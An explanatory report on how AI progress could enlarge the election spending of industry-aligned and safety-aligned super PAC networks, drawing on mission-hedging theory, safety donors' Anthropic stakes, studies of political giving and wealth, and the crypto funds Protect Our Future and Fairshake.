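# Do the political funds of the AI industry and of AI safety donors grow together as AI advances?

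## How AI progress could turn into political money

Two rival networks of political groups in the United States raise money to influence AI regulation. One wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, while the other wants binding safeguards on the most advanced systems. Both spent heavily on the November 2026 congressional elections. AI-focused super PACs, committees that may spend without limit on elections, spent a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

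Much of the money on both sides comes from people and firms that hold shares in AI companies. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) reports that by September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were each worth close to $1 trillion and were moving towards stock market listings. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is one of the largest donors to the network that wants light regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of its staff give to the network that wants safeguards. A rise in AI share prices therefore makes donors to both networks richer.

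As AI advances, the two funds grow at the same rate only under fairly narrow conditions. If one side's shares are easier to sell, or its donors are more willing to give, the balance of spending can shift a lot even if nobody changes their mind about regulation.

### The two sides and their legal vehicles

In this report, the industry side means donors and groups that want light AI regulation and a single set of federal rules. Its main network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with backing from Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The safety side means donors and groups that want binding safeguards on advanced AI, and its main network is Public First. The two sides are a little closer than these labels suggest. Both networks support some guardrails, including protections for children online, according to a news article that Rep. Lieu's office republished.

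Anthropic sells AI models and is also the largest known funder of the safety side. The Campaign Legal Center, which is concerned with corporate influence in general, counts Anthropic's gifts as AI industry money. But for a contest over regulation, the relevant way to sort donors is by what they want from government, which puts Anthropic on the safety side.

Most of the money moves through super PACs and 501(c)(4) groups. A super PAC may take unlimited sums from individuals, companies and unions, but may not give to federal candidates or coordinate its spending with them, according to the Federal Election Commission's guide *Registering as a Super PAC*. It mainly buys independent expenditures, which are communications that openly call for a candidate's election or defeat and that no campaign has helped to plan. A 501(c)(4) group is an advocacy nonprofit, named after a section of the tax code,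 that does not have to name its donors as a super PAC does. The IRS, the federal tax agency, lets such a group lobby as its main activity and do some election work, as long as the election work is not its main activity. A 501(c)(4) group can also give to a super PAC, which then reports the nonprofit as its donor, so the original giver may stay hidden, as the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* pointed out.

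### The chain from progress to a war chest

AI progress can add to political funds through a series of steps, any of which can fail. Better AI models can raise a company's valuation, which makes its owners wealthier. If the owners can use some of that wealth now, they may give part of it to political funds.

Progress raises a company's valuation when investors expect to earn more from it. They have had reason to expect this. The Campaign Legal Center put the revenue of the American AI market at about $41 billion in 2025, and by some measures it had already passed $100 billion in 2026. But companies that build better models may not earn more from them. If several companies reach the same ability at about the same time, much of the gain will go to their customers because of competition. Chipmakers may capture another part. Share prices also reflect expectations, so a breakthrough that investors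 already expected changes them little, and progress that falls short of the forecast can lower them.

Who gains from a higher valuation depends on who owns the shares. When a company raises money by issuing new shares, its valuation rises partly because it now holds the new investors' cash, while each existing owner's percentage shrinks. A founder's fortune can therefore grow more slowly than the valuation. The gain also depends on how much of a person's wealth is in lab equity, meaning shares or share rights in a company that builds frontier AI models. If lab equity doubles in price, the fortune of an employee who has nearly everything in it nearly doubles, while that of a venture capitalist with stakes in dozens of unrelated firms may rise by a few percent.

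Some political money does not depend on AI valuations. Meta put $45 million into one super PAC project to fight state AI bills and was putting $65 million into two more super PACs, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players*. Meta's advertising business could cover such sums even if AI valuations fell.

The next obstacle is turning shares into money. The liquid share is the part of a fortune that its owner can sell or give away now, and it may be small for the staff of a private company. They usually have to wait for a stock market listing or a tender offer, an organised sale in which they may sell some shares to investors. After a listing, a lock-up typically stops insiders from selling for some months. Charitable giving can also permanently reduce what a donor can spend on elections. Money in a donor-advised fund, a type of charitable account, is already committed to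 charity, and charities may not engage in any campaign activity, as the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (2025) explains. Someone who has moved most of a fortune into such an account can therefore be a major philanthropist with little to spend on elections.

The political share is the part of liquid wealth that a donor gives to politics. The FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs* lists foreign nationals and federal contractors among those whose money a super PAC may not accept. Other donors choose how much to give, and they can become less willing even as their fortunes grow. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that AI super PACs cut back sharply on congressional races after the 2026 primaries, as public anger over data centres and jobs mounted. The committees made that decision, not their donors,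 but donors can reach the same conclusion. Stan reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2026 that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

AI progress may also directly increase the share of their money that investors and safety donors spend on politics. A more profitable industry gives investors more to protect from regulation, and the same progress may alarm safety donors into giving a larger share of what they have. There is no obvious reason why the two increases should be equal.

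Even a completed gift may never be spent on elections. Anthropic has given millions of dollars to Public First Action, the 501(c)(4) group in the Public First network, on the condition that the group does not use the money on elections, according to Sledge. Such a gift can still increase campaign spending, because the group can use the restricted money for its policy work and have more unrestricted money left for campaigns.

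### A formula for one side, and a ratio for both

For either side, the middle of the chain reduces to three factors:

political money = wealth × liquid share × political share

Wealth is a stock and giving is a flow, so the political share needs a period attached to it, most naturally a two-year election cycle. The resource ratio is industry-side political money divided by safety-side political money, measured in the same way and at the same date. With W for wealth, L for liquid share and P for political share, it splits into three smaller ratios:

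resource ratio = (W industry ÷ W safety) × (L industry ÷ L safety) × (P industry ÷ P safety)

If AI progress multiplies both sides' wealth by the same number, the wealth ratio does not change. The resource ratio then stays constant only if the product of the liquidity ratio and the willingness-to-give ratio also stays constant. This happens if neither ratio changes, or if a change in one happens to cancel a change in the other.

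An invented example makes the sizes easier to see. None of these figures is an estimate of either side's actual wealth.

| Illustration only | Industry side | Safety side | Resource ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $100bn × 20% × 0.5% = $100m | $50bn × 4% × 1% = $20m | 5 |
| All wealth doubles | $200bn × 20% × 0.5% = $200m | $100bn × 4% × 1% = $40m | 5 |
| Wealth doubles and safety donors can sell more shares | $200bn × 20% × 0.5% = $200m | $100bn × 20% × 1% = $200m | 1 |
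| Wealth doubles and industry donors halve their political share | $200bn × 20% × 0.25% = $100m | $100bn × 4% × 1% = $40m | 2.5 |

If everybody's wealth doubles, the industry side still has five times as much money as the safety side, but its lead grows from $80 million to $160 million. If the same rise in wealth comes with a change in who can sell their shares, that lead disappears.

The formula treats each side as one donor with average habits. This is nearly true of Leading the Future. Four people gave $75 million of the $75.54 million that its lead super PAC had reported raising by the end of March 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, which compiles federal filings. With so few donors, the political share jumps when one person decides to give or not to give, rather than moving smoothly with share prices.

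### Four measures of a war chest

Press reports use "war chest" for at least four different sums. The announced figure is the amount a group says donors have given or promised. The filed figure is the receipts its super PACs report to the FEC. Money spent, in the narrow sense, means independent expenditures. Money in the bank is the cash left on a given day.

Announced and filed totals can differ widely even for one network. Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and had $70 million on hand at the end of the year, NOTUS reported, while the lead super PAC's filing listed receipts of $50.3 million. The super PAC and its affiliates reported $49.6 million in cash in their filings, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). The announced total covered advocacy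 nonprofits, which do not file such reports, and may have included unpaid pledges.

The choice of measure matters even more when comparing the two sides. The table draws on the Axios guide, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), and a July 2026 snapshot from *Networks*, Citation Needed's tracker of technology money in politics.

| Measure | Date | Industry side | Safety side | Ratio | Source |
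|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | February 2026 | over $125m | nearly $50m | about 2.5 | Axios |
| Filed receipts | July 2026 | $75.8m | $9.2m | about 8 | Citation Needed |
| Spent (independent expenditures) | July 2026 | $24.7m | $20.8m | about 1.2 | Citation Needed |
| In the bank (super PACs only) | 30 June 2026 | $31.5m | $2.1m | about 15 | Axios |

The safety side's super PACs appear to have spent more than twice what they raised because the tracker's receipts seem to omit large transfers from the nonprofit Public First Action. Transformer found that Jobs and Democracy PAC, the network's committee for supporting Democrats, had reported $20.74 million in receipts by the end of September, including $15.4 million from Public First Action and $4.05 million from a sister super PAC. Adding up all the committees' receipts would count the sister PAC's money twice, but excluding every internal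 transfer would leave out the nonprofit's $15.4 million, which appears nowhere else in the filings. Unpaid bills aside, the safety super PACs must have taken in at least the $20.8 million they had spent by July, so the ratio of industry to safety receipts was at most about 3.6.

The measures also differ in timing, because super PACs report large independent expenditures within a day or two but receipts only at set intervals. According to Transformer, Building the Future, a late addition to the industry network, had spent $2.51 million by 1 December 2026, but its latest filing, which covered receipts to the end of September, showed none. "Spent" can mean independent expenditures alone, but in the filings it also includes transfers. By the end of March, Leading the Future's lead super PAC had "spent" $24.39 million, including $20 million transferred to two affiliated super PACs, but had made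 no independent expenditures. Neither meaning covers a nonprofit's issue advertisements, which can praise or criticise a candidate by name as long as they avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat".

Cash in the bank is the most erratic of the four measures, because a side that spends early looks poor. It also depends on which accounts are counted. At the end of March 2026, Leading the Future's lead super PAC had about $51 million and the three Public First super PACs had about $2.8 million, a ratio of 18. But Brad Carson, a former congressman who helps lead the nonprofit Public First Action, told Axios that it had more than $50 million (*AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). Adding that sum lowers the ratio to about 1. The true ratio was probably somewhat higher, because the industry network also has a nonprofit, Build American AI, whose cash outsiders can't check.

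Receipts come closest to what the formula describes, because they record what donors gave over a period. Spending depends on when strategists choose to buy advertising, and a bank balance is only the money they have not yet spent. But filed receipts miss money that stays inside nonprofits, which probably makes the industry side's lead look larger than it is. For example, Anthropic's $20 million gift in early 2026 went to a nonprofit, and it was more than twice the safety side's filed receipts in the July snapshot.

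## 2017 to 2024: why some safety donors chose to hold AI shares

Some of the safety side's wealth rises with AI share prices because a few donors chose to buy AI shares years before either network of super PACs existed. One of their arguments was mission hedging, which means investing so that a donor has more money in scenarios where their cause needs it more.

### How mission hedging works

When a firm profits from an activity that a foundation fights, most foundations either sell their shares in the firm or ignore the conflict. In *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2015), the economist Brigitte Roth Tran argued that some should instead buy more of these shares than an ordinary investor would. The full model is in a Federal Reserve working paper (Roth Tran 2017), and *American Economic Review: Insights* published the final article in 2019.

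The American Economic Association's *Mission insurance* (2019) gives the example of a foundation that wants to end smoking and owns tobacco shares. If the tobacco company succeeds in weakening advertising laws, its share price rises, and the foundation has more money to fight back. If the company goes out of business, the foundation loses its investment but no longer needs the money.

Members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good per dollar, applied the idea to other causes. One of their examples was a climate foundation with $1 million to invest. The example uses invented numbers and measures good done in years of healthy life.

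| | Mild warming | Severe warming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good done per $1,000 given | 10 | 100 | |
| Return on oil shares | $10,000 | $60,000 | $35,000 |
| Return on a diversified portfolio | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Good done with the oil returns | 100 | 6,000 | 3,050 |
| Good done with the diversified returns | 500 | 5,000 | 2,750 |

The two climates are equally likely. The oil shares earn less on average, but they do more good, because most of the money arrives when each dollar achieves ten times as much.

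In Roth Tran's model, a foundation first divides its endowment among assets. A shock then changes both the level of the harmful activity and the returns on the assets. Finally, the foundation spends everything it has on reducing the harm. Let U_A be the value to the foundation of one more dollar at that last stage. Moving a little money from an ordinary asset k into shares j of the objectionable firm changes the foundation's expected utility, per dollar of endowment, at the rate

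E[U_A] × E[r_j − r_k] + (β_j − β_k) × Cov(U_A, r_m − r_f) + Cov(U_A, ε_j − ε_k)

Here r_j and r_k are the returns on the two assets, r_m is the return on the whole market, and r_f is the return on a riskless asset. β measures how strongly an asset moves with the market, and ε is the part of its return that is specific to the firm. The first term is the difference in expected returns. The second is positive if the firm moves more with the market than the ordinary asset does and the foundation's money does more good when the market is up. The third is the hedge. Ordinary investors diversify away firm-specific risk, but a foundation can gain from it if the firm does well in the situations where the foundation's money does the most good.

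So if the two assets have the same expected return and market risk, the foundation should hold more of the objectionable firm than an ordinary investor would. This holds only if a dollar does more good when there is more harm. Roth Tran gave two ways that can happen. Each additional loss may do more harm than the one before, as when losing the last patch of a species' habitat matters far more than losing the first. Or the remedy may work in proportion to the problem. For example, an advertising campaign that persuades a fixed percentage of smokers to quit helps more people when more people smoke.

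The basic model also assumes that buying the shares does not add to the harm. Roth Tran thought this was usually safe to assume when a foundation buys shares on the stock market. Roth Tran cited a theoretical study that estimated that environmentally minded investors would have to account for at least 20% of all investment in a polluting firm before their withdrawal made it clean up. But someone who buys newly issued shares from a start-up gives the company money to spend, and the stock market evidence is of little use in judging that case.

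Effective altruists disagreed about how often the other conditions hold. A firm's share price may not rise with the harm it does. If oil becomes cheaper to extract, for example, companies may sell more of it at a lower price and earn no more. A bigger problem may also be harder to solve, or may attract so many other donors that one more dollar achieves less. A serious AI accident could also show that the technology is dangerous while lowering the price of AI shares, so donors who held them would have less money just when the public was ready to listen.

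### Estimates for AI

A 2022 model put rough numbers on the argument for donors who worry about AI. It compares investing a donor's next dollar in AI shares with investing it in a diversified portfolio bought partly with borrowed money. The better choice depends on how the value of a dollar changes with AI progress, how volatile that progress is, and how closely the best available investment follows it. The expected speed of progress doesn't affect the result, because a hedge only protects against surprises.

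The estimates of volatility ranged from about 4% to 20% a year, depending on what was used as a stand-in for AI progress. Forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive gave the lowest figures, 4% to 9%. Scores on machine learning benchmarks gave about 15%, and the revenues of American industries in general gave 18% to 20%. The forecasts are closest to what donors care about, but there were few of them, while the revenue data covered 40 years but had little to do with AI.

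The correlation between AI progress and a simple hedge was 0.3 at best. Semiconductor shares, the closest thing to an AI industry with a long enough record, had a correlation of 0.17 with benchmark scores, compared with 0.15 for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Chip shares would therefore have been barely better as a hedge than the whole market.

The next table shows how strong the correlation had to be before AI shares beat a leveraged portfolio of the world's shares and bonds.

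| Volatility of AI progress | Correlation needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 15% | 0.3 |
| 10% | 0.5 |
| Below 10% | No plausible value |

Even under optimistic assumptions, AI shares did worse than a portfolio tilted towards shares with traits historically linked to higher returns, such as a low price relative to assets.

A diversified portfolio usually does better than AI shares because it carries less risk, so an investor can borrow to buy more of it and get a higher expected return at the same risk. If that return is five percentage points higher, AI shares must do five points better than usual to match it. A commercial hedge is easier to justify. A baker with a 10% profit margin whose only cost is wheat loses nearly half the profit if wheat rises by 5%, so insurance against the price of wheat is worth a lot. By contrast, when AI progress runs 5% ahead of expectations, a safety donor's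 dollar probably becomes only slightly more valuable.

That last step is the weakest part of the model, since nobody has measured how the value of safety spending varies with AI progress. The main version assumes that it rises in proportion to that progress. But if AI advances too fast for researchers to use the money, each dollar may achieve less, in which case a donor should hold fewer AI shares. In another version, where wealth keeps compounding until transformative AI arrives, the diversified portfolio did better under every plausible setting.

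Readers of the model pointed out that people often confuse two reasons for buying AI shares. One is that money is more useful if AI progresses quickly. The other is that the market underestimates AI, in which case anyone who wants to be rich should buy. The model was a test of the first reason, based on the assumption that AI shares would earn no more than the stock market as a whole. Its conclusion was sensitive to that assumption. Even with a weak hedge, AI shares needed to beat the stock market by only one percentage point a year to look better than the leveraged global portfolio, though they needed ten points to beat the tilted one. Donors who bought early and did very well may therefore have been right that the market underestimated AI, even if mission hedging was not a good reason to buy.

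*When to diversify?*, which appeared after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offers a simpler way to see how much a hedge is worth. With R for the growth of a donor's portfolio and I for the good done per dollar when the donor gives,

expected impact = money now × E[I] × (E[R] + Cov(R, I ÷ E[I]))

The covariance works like an additional return, which the post calls the mission-correlated return. It equals the correlation between the investment and impact per dollar, multiplied by the volatility of each. If the correlation is 0.3, AI shares have a volatility of 25% and impact per dollar has a volatility of 15%, it comes to 0.3 × 0.25 × 0.15, or about 1.1 percentage points a year. That is useful but small next to the yearly swings in AI shares. In one of the post's worked examples, which uses similar assumptions, a donor who cares only about AI risk, and whose giving becomes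 more effective when AI progresses rapidly, might plausibly keep 20% of a portfolio in AI shares.

But the same formula can give a negative number. If a donor buys shares in a company where allies already hold much of their wealth, they will all be rich at the same time, and the best projects will already have funding. *When to diversify?* predicted that this effect would be the larger one for most effective altruists and advised them to own assets that their fellow donors did not.

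### The early stakes in Anthropic

In May 2021 Anthropic announced that it had raised $124 million in its first large funding round (Anthropic 2021). Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a long-standing funder of AI safety work, led the round. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main funder of the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, also invested. Anthropic said that Tallinn invested again in its next round, led by Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX.

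Tallinn has since said that the policy behind the investment is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, and that Moskovitz's policy is similar in practice. He gave three reasons for his policy. First, well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, so venture capitalists would probably have funded Anthropic if safety donors had not. Second, he gives more when his net worth is higher. Third, his giving is needed more if AI advances faster, which is Roth Tran's condition that a dollar must be worth more when the problem is worse.

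The first reason matters most, because this was new money for a young company rather than a purchase of another investor's shares. Tallinn thought that Anthropic could have raised as much elsewhere, perhaps on better terms. That is plausible, since the team was experienced and came from OpenAI, and other start-ups by former OpenAI staff did raise venture capital. But Tallinn also had the impression that the founders did not want investors' demand for profit to shape their early strategy, and he accepted that investors known to care about safety might have helped them recruit. If so, the safety donors provided something that ordinary venture capitalists could not.

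Both investments were quite different from the one in the 2022 model, which was a basket of listed technology companies, most of which had only a small part of their business in AI. Anthropic works only on AI, so its value should follow AI progress more closely, although it also depends on whether Anthropic keeps up with its rivals. Its shares were also much harder to sell. Tallinn has acknowledged that the policy works badly if very powerful AI arrives soon, because money in start-ups may still be locked up when it is needed. In the formula for political money, the hedge raised wealth but kept the liquid share low.

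The law also limits how these gains can be used in elections. Moskovitz transferred the Anthropic stake to a charity in 2025, when it was reportedly worth about $500 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. That money can fund research but not election campaigns, although Moskovitz can still make political gifts from the rest of his large fortune. Tallinn is Estonian, and super PACs cannot legally accept his money unless he has American citizenship or permanent residence. So the two best-known early hedges added much more to the money available for AI safety philanthropy than to the money available for elections.

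### The case for divesting

Many people who worry about AI think safety donors should not own AI shares, and compare it to climate donors owning oil companies. Their main concern is not that the investment directly helps the companies grow, and for publicly traded shares that effect seems small. *When to diversify?* cites an estimate that a dollar invested in an average listed American company increases its size by about three cents, with a smaller effect for the largest companies.

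The more serious worry is conflicts of interest. A donor with a large stake in an AI company has a reason to put off selling, to believe that plenty of time is left, and to oppose rules that would hurt the company. Moving the shares into a donor-advised fund removes the personal profit, but the donor may still hope to give away a billion dollars rather than a hundred million. Roth Tran noticed a version of this problem in 2017, that a foundation's staff may fight an objectionable firm less hard if their pay comes from an endowment that depends on it.

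Such a conflict could change what safety donors support without reducing how much they give. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported a prediction that donors from the AI industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". The article said it was reasonable to expect little of Anthropic's money to reach groups such as PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, while groups whose work makes Anthropic look responsible might do well. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.) One Anthropic employee has replied that they hardly think about the value of their shares when they argue inside the company for costly safety measures, and that selling would make little difference because colleagues with much larger holdings plan to give to the same causes.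 This is a good defence of one person's decision to hold shares, but it implies that Anthropic's employees as a group have a financial reason to want the company to succeed.

Some people chose not to invest. The computer scientist Wei Dai turned down a chance to buy into Anthropic, partly to avoid signalling approval of its plans and partly to avoid becoming biased in its favour. Tallinn had also hesitated because investing might signal approval. He called the general criticism fair, but was not convinced that the world would clearly have been better if he had declined.

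The usual reply to calls for divestment is that it would cost too much. Suppose AI companies make up 5% of the stock market and powerful AI raises their share to 50%. AI shares will then have grown ten times as much as the market, so a donor who held an index fund will have 90% less than one who put the same amount into AI shares. A donor who avoided AI companies will have about 95% less. Oil shares offer no comparable prospect, so climate donors are only a partial comparison.

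But this reply holds only if donors will have time to spend the money and can use it best during fast progress. Some advocates of divestment dispute both points. They argue that if safety depends on slowing AI down, the best opportunity may come after a crash, so donors should own assets that hold their value when AI shares fall. They also fear that a crash would make safety advocates look alarmist and wipe out their funds at the same time.

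### What the models leave out

None of these models includes an opponent whose budget also grows. In Roth Tran's model, only the foundation spends money, and the harmful activity is a level that the foundation tries to reduce. In the 2022 model, the value of a dollar depends on AI progress and on how much money the donor has. *When to diversify?* comes closest, because impact per dollar in its model could in principle fall when opponents become richer, but its examples count only the wealth of allies. Some effective altruists warned that an industry's lobbying might far exceed a hedger's money, but they did not work out the consequences.

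The tobacco example shows this omission. When the company's lobbying weakens advertising laws, the foundation's endowment rises, but so do the company's profits, and the company can spend some of them on more lobbying. The foundation probably owns a tiny part of the company, so its gain in dollars is likely far smaller than the company's.

Industry money offsets safety donors' gains less in research than in elections. If a donor's AI shares triple in value, the donor can pay for up to three times as much safety research, or somewhat less if the boom also raises researchers' salaries. Industry money can make that research more urgent by speeding up AI development, but it does not invalidate findings that safety researchers have already made. In elections, the two sides often buy advertising for opposing candidates in the same race, so the effect of one side's spending depends on how much the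 other side spends.

In the earlier illustration, the industry side had 5 times the safety donors' resources, and that ratio held when both sides' wealth grew at the same rate. If the industry side's wealth tripled while the safety donors' money did not grow, the ratio would rise to 15. Politically, then, AI shares mainly help safety donors avoid falling further behind.

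## 2022 to 2024: cryptocurrency fortunes as a first test

Mission hedging can make safety donors richer when AI advances, but richer donors won't necessarily spend more on elections. Before the AI super PACs existed, evidence on whether donors spend more as they get richer came from social science studies of how political gifts respond to income and wealth, and from two large election funds paid for by sudden cryptocurrency fortunes.

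### How giving responds to wealth

The wealth elasticity of political giving is roughly the percentage by which a donor's gifts rise when their wealth rises by 1%. If wealth is multiplied by g and the elasticity is e, gifts are multiplied by g^e. The table shows how much a donor who gives $10 million would give after their fortune triples, assuming the liquid share stays the same.

| Elasticity | New giving | Change in the political share |
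|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $17m | Falls by 42% |
| 1 | $30m | None |
| 1.5 | $52m | Rises by 73% |

If the two sides' elasticities differed, the resource ratio would change even if their wealth grew at the same rate. Suppose both sides' fortunes triple, and the elasticity is 1.5 for industry donors and 0.5 for safety donors. Industry giving grows 5.2 times and safety giving 1.7 times, so an industry lead of 5 to 1 becomes 15 to 1.

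The most direct evidence on very rich donors comes from the Forbes 400, an annual list of the wealthiest Americans. In *Rising Economic Inequality and Campaign Contributions from Very Wealthy Americans*, Bonica and Rosenthal tracked the political gifts of people on the list from 1982 to 2014, while the 400's share of all American wealth rose from 1.4% to 4.0%. They found that giving rose in direct proportion to wealth (an elasticity of about 1). But Republican donors' giving responded much more to changes in their own wealth than Democratic donors' giving did, and top Democratic donors did not usually give more when they became richer.

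So two groups of very rich people can respond differently to the same boom. Bonica and Rosenthal also noted that rich liberals face a trade-off, because they may pay more tax if the candidates they support win. Safety donors with lab equity face a similar trade-off, but nobody has shown that such trade-offs explain the difference between the parties.

Wealth and giving could also rise together for another reason, such as business owners becoming more interested in politics. In *Income Inequality and Campaign Contributions*, Larcinese and Parmigiani (2026) tried to isolate the effect of money by studying the 1986 tax reform, which benefited wealthy taxpayers most. Using data on small neighbourhoods, they found that the reform caused a spike in individual contributions, mostly from people with the highest incomes. The effect was similar for both parties. This doesn't necessarily contradict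 the Forbes 400 result, because high earners are a much larger group than the 400 richest people, and a tax cut provides cash while a rise in share prices may not.

*Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2002) found a similar elasticity for income. In elections for governor from 1976 to 2000, a 1% rise in a state's income per person went with a rise of about 1% in campaign spending per person. After controlling for income, the study found no separate effect of government spending. If donors were mainly buying favours, a bigger government should have attracted more money.

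Their title refers to a puzzle that the economist Gordon Tullock raised in 1972. Companies spend little on influencing government decisions, even though those decisions are worth hundreds of billions of dollars to them. The sugar industry, for example, gave about $192,000 in 1985, the year in which Congress kept a subsidy worth more than $5 billion over five years. If political gifts earned such returns, firms should have given much more, but 40% of the 500 largest companies had no political action committee.

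Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that most political giving is a form of consumption. People give because they care about politics and can afford to, much as they give to charity. In the 1997–98 election cycle, 94 top executives at 12 large corporations gave an average of $7,500, only about 0.05% of their pay. This was well below the legal limit, so the limit does not explain why they gave so little.

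That study describes a system in which 21 million people gave an average of $115 each. Super PACs appeared only in 2010, after the courts removed limits on gifts to groups that spend independently of campaigns. Political Wire's *How Billionaires Took Over American Politics* (2025) quotes a Washington Post investigation which found that the 100 richest Americans gave almost 140 times as much to politics in 2024 as in 2000. Their wealth grew far less, so most of the increase must have come from giving a larger share of their wealth to politics. The removal of legal limits explains part of it, although Bonica and Rosenthal found that giving had been concentrating among the richest donors since long before 2010. Motives changed too. John Catsimatidis, a property and oil billionaire, gave $2.4 million in 2024, nearly twice as much as in 2016, and said he felt more urgency because the parties had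 moved so far apart, according to Star Tribune's *How billionaires took over American politics*.

An elasticity of about 1 is therefore a reasonable starting point for a large group of donors. It is much less useful for predicting what five or ten people will do, and a handful of donors paid for both crypto funds.

### Protect Our Future and the collapse of FTX

Protect Our Future was a super PAC whose stated aim was to elect politicians who would prepare for pandemics. It started in January 2022 with $10 million and spent about $24 million in that year's Democratic primaries. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had given it more than $23 million by June. Another FTX executive, Nishad Singh, gave $1 million. The group spent the most, at least $7 million, on Carrick Flynn, a first-time candidate for a House seat in Oregon, who lost the primary.

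Protect Our Future focused on pandemics, so it was not a safety-side fund in the AI contest. But its main donor came from the effective altruism movement, which also supplied much of the early money for AI safety, and FTX had led an investment round in Anthropic.

Bankman-Fried gave most of the money while the price of crypto was falling, because the primaries took place then. Bitcoin peaked near $69,000 in November 2021 and had dropped to about $20,000 by the end of June 2022. The $23 million was also only about 0.1% of his fortune, which Forbes had estimated at $24 billion that spring. In May he said he might spend as much as $1 billion on the 2024 elections, but he backed away from that figure in October.

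FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, after customers tried to withdraw their deposits and the exchange did not have the money. Most of Bankman-Fried's fortune was in shares of his own companies and digital tokens tied to them, and it became almost worthless within days. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later. Prosecutors said he had used customers' money to make more than $100 million in political contributions.

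Protect Our Future had stopped spending by the end of August, so FTX's collapse did not interrupt its campaigns, but it did end any prospect of a larger fund for 2024. In February 2023 FTX's new managers asked politicians and political groups to return money they had received from the company or its executives.

The bankruptcy also took a large stake in Anthropic away from a donor who might have used it for AI safety. FTX's managers sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to repay creditors. At Anthropic's 2026 valuation, those shares would probably be worth tens of billions of dollars.

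### Fairshake's donors and method

The crypto industry built its next election fund within a year of the FTX collapse. Fairshake, a super PAC that began raising money in 2023, has two affiliates, Defend American Jobs, which supports Republicans, and Protect Progress, which supports Democrats. By the end of January 2024, Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange, had given $24.5 million, and Andreessen Horowitz and the payments company Ripple at least $20 million each, according to Axios' *Crypto heads toward 2024 election with $85 million war chest* (2024). In June 2024, Molly White of the newsletter Citation Needed found that Fairshake had raised $177.9 million, more than any other super PAC.

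Public Citizen's *Cryptobros United* (2024) reported that more than half of the first $102 million came directly from companies, mainly Coinbase and Ripple. Andreessen Horowitz's $25 million gift in May 2024 is harder to classify, because the filing attributes half of it to each of the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Fortune (2024) put the firm's total at $47 million after that gift.

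Fairshake supported friendly candidates in both parties and attacked a few prominent opponents. In early 2024 it spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, who lost California's Senate primary. That autumn Defend American Jobs spent about $40 million to unseat Sherrod Brown of Ohio, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, who also lost. The advertisements were mostly about other subjects, since few voters choose a candidate because of crypto policy.

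This method gives donors a reason to build a large balance early. A politician who sees $100 million in a hostile super PAC's account may avoid a fight with the industry, and then the super PAC never has to spend the money. Public Citizen quoted Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, as saying, "Money moves the needle." AI donors later followed the crypto model closely, as the Campaign Legal Center observed, most obviously in Leading the Future.

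### Prices, regulation and the election calendar

Fairshake's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2024), which covers May 2024, makes it possible to compare the super PAC's income with crypto prices. The 2023 figure is the total that White reported minus Fairshake's receipts from January to May 2024. Bitcoin prices are approximate.

| Period | Fairshake's receipts | Bitcoin price, start to end |
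|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $85.7m | $17,000 to $42,000 |
| January to April 2024 | $7.1m | $42,000 to $61,000 |
| May 2024 | $85.0m | $61,000 to $68,000 |

Fairshake's receipts did not follow bitcoin's price from month to month. Bitcoin rose by about 45% in the first four months of 2024 and reached a record in March, but Fairshake received little money in that period. It raised similar sums in 2023 and in May 2024, although bitcoin stayed below $45,000 throughout 2023, well under its 2021 peak, and was worth far more in 2024. Higher prices may have reassured the companies that they could afford another large gift, but three periods are too few to measure how strongly donations respond to prices.

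Regulation probably explains more. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Ripple in 2020 and Coinbase in June 2023. Both companies faced rulings that could have ended important parts of their business, so their gifts look much more like investments than the consumption that Ansolabehere and colleagues described. A few large companies also dominated the industry, so each could expect a good part of the benefit from friendlier rules. In an industry with hundreds of similar firms, each would be tempted to let the others pay.

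Coinbase gave Fairshake another $25 million on 30 May 2024, according to Fairshake's filing, the day before President Biden vetoed a bill on holding crypto for customers. Fortune (2024) reported the gift on 3 June, so it appeared to follow the veto. The veto came too late to have prompted the gift, but Biden had threatened to veto the bill earlier that month, so the dispute may still have influenced Coinbase.

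The election calendar fits the dates better. Four gifts supplied nearly all of May's $85 million:

| Donor | Date received | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Ripple | 15 May | $25m |
| Jump Crypto | 24 May | $10m |
| Andreessen Horowitz | 30 May | $25m |
| Coinbase | 30 May | $25m |

The money arrived about five months before the general election, in time to reserve autumn advertising. Ripple, Andreessen Horowitz and Coinbase gave identical sums, although they were very different in size. If each had given a fixed percentage of its wealth, the sums would have differed. It seems more likely that they agreed on equal contributions or that each considered what the others were giving.

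Coinbase paid almost all of its share in USDC, a digital token designed to stay worth one dollar. Because the company had its own revenue, it could give without anyone selling shares, whereas the staff of a private AI company would have to sell shares first.

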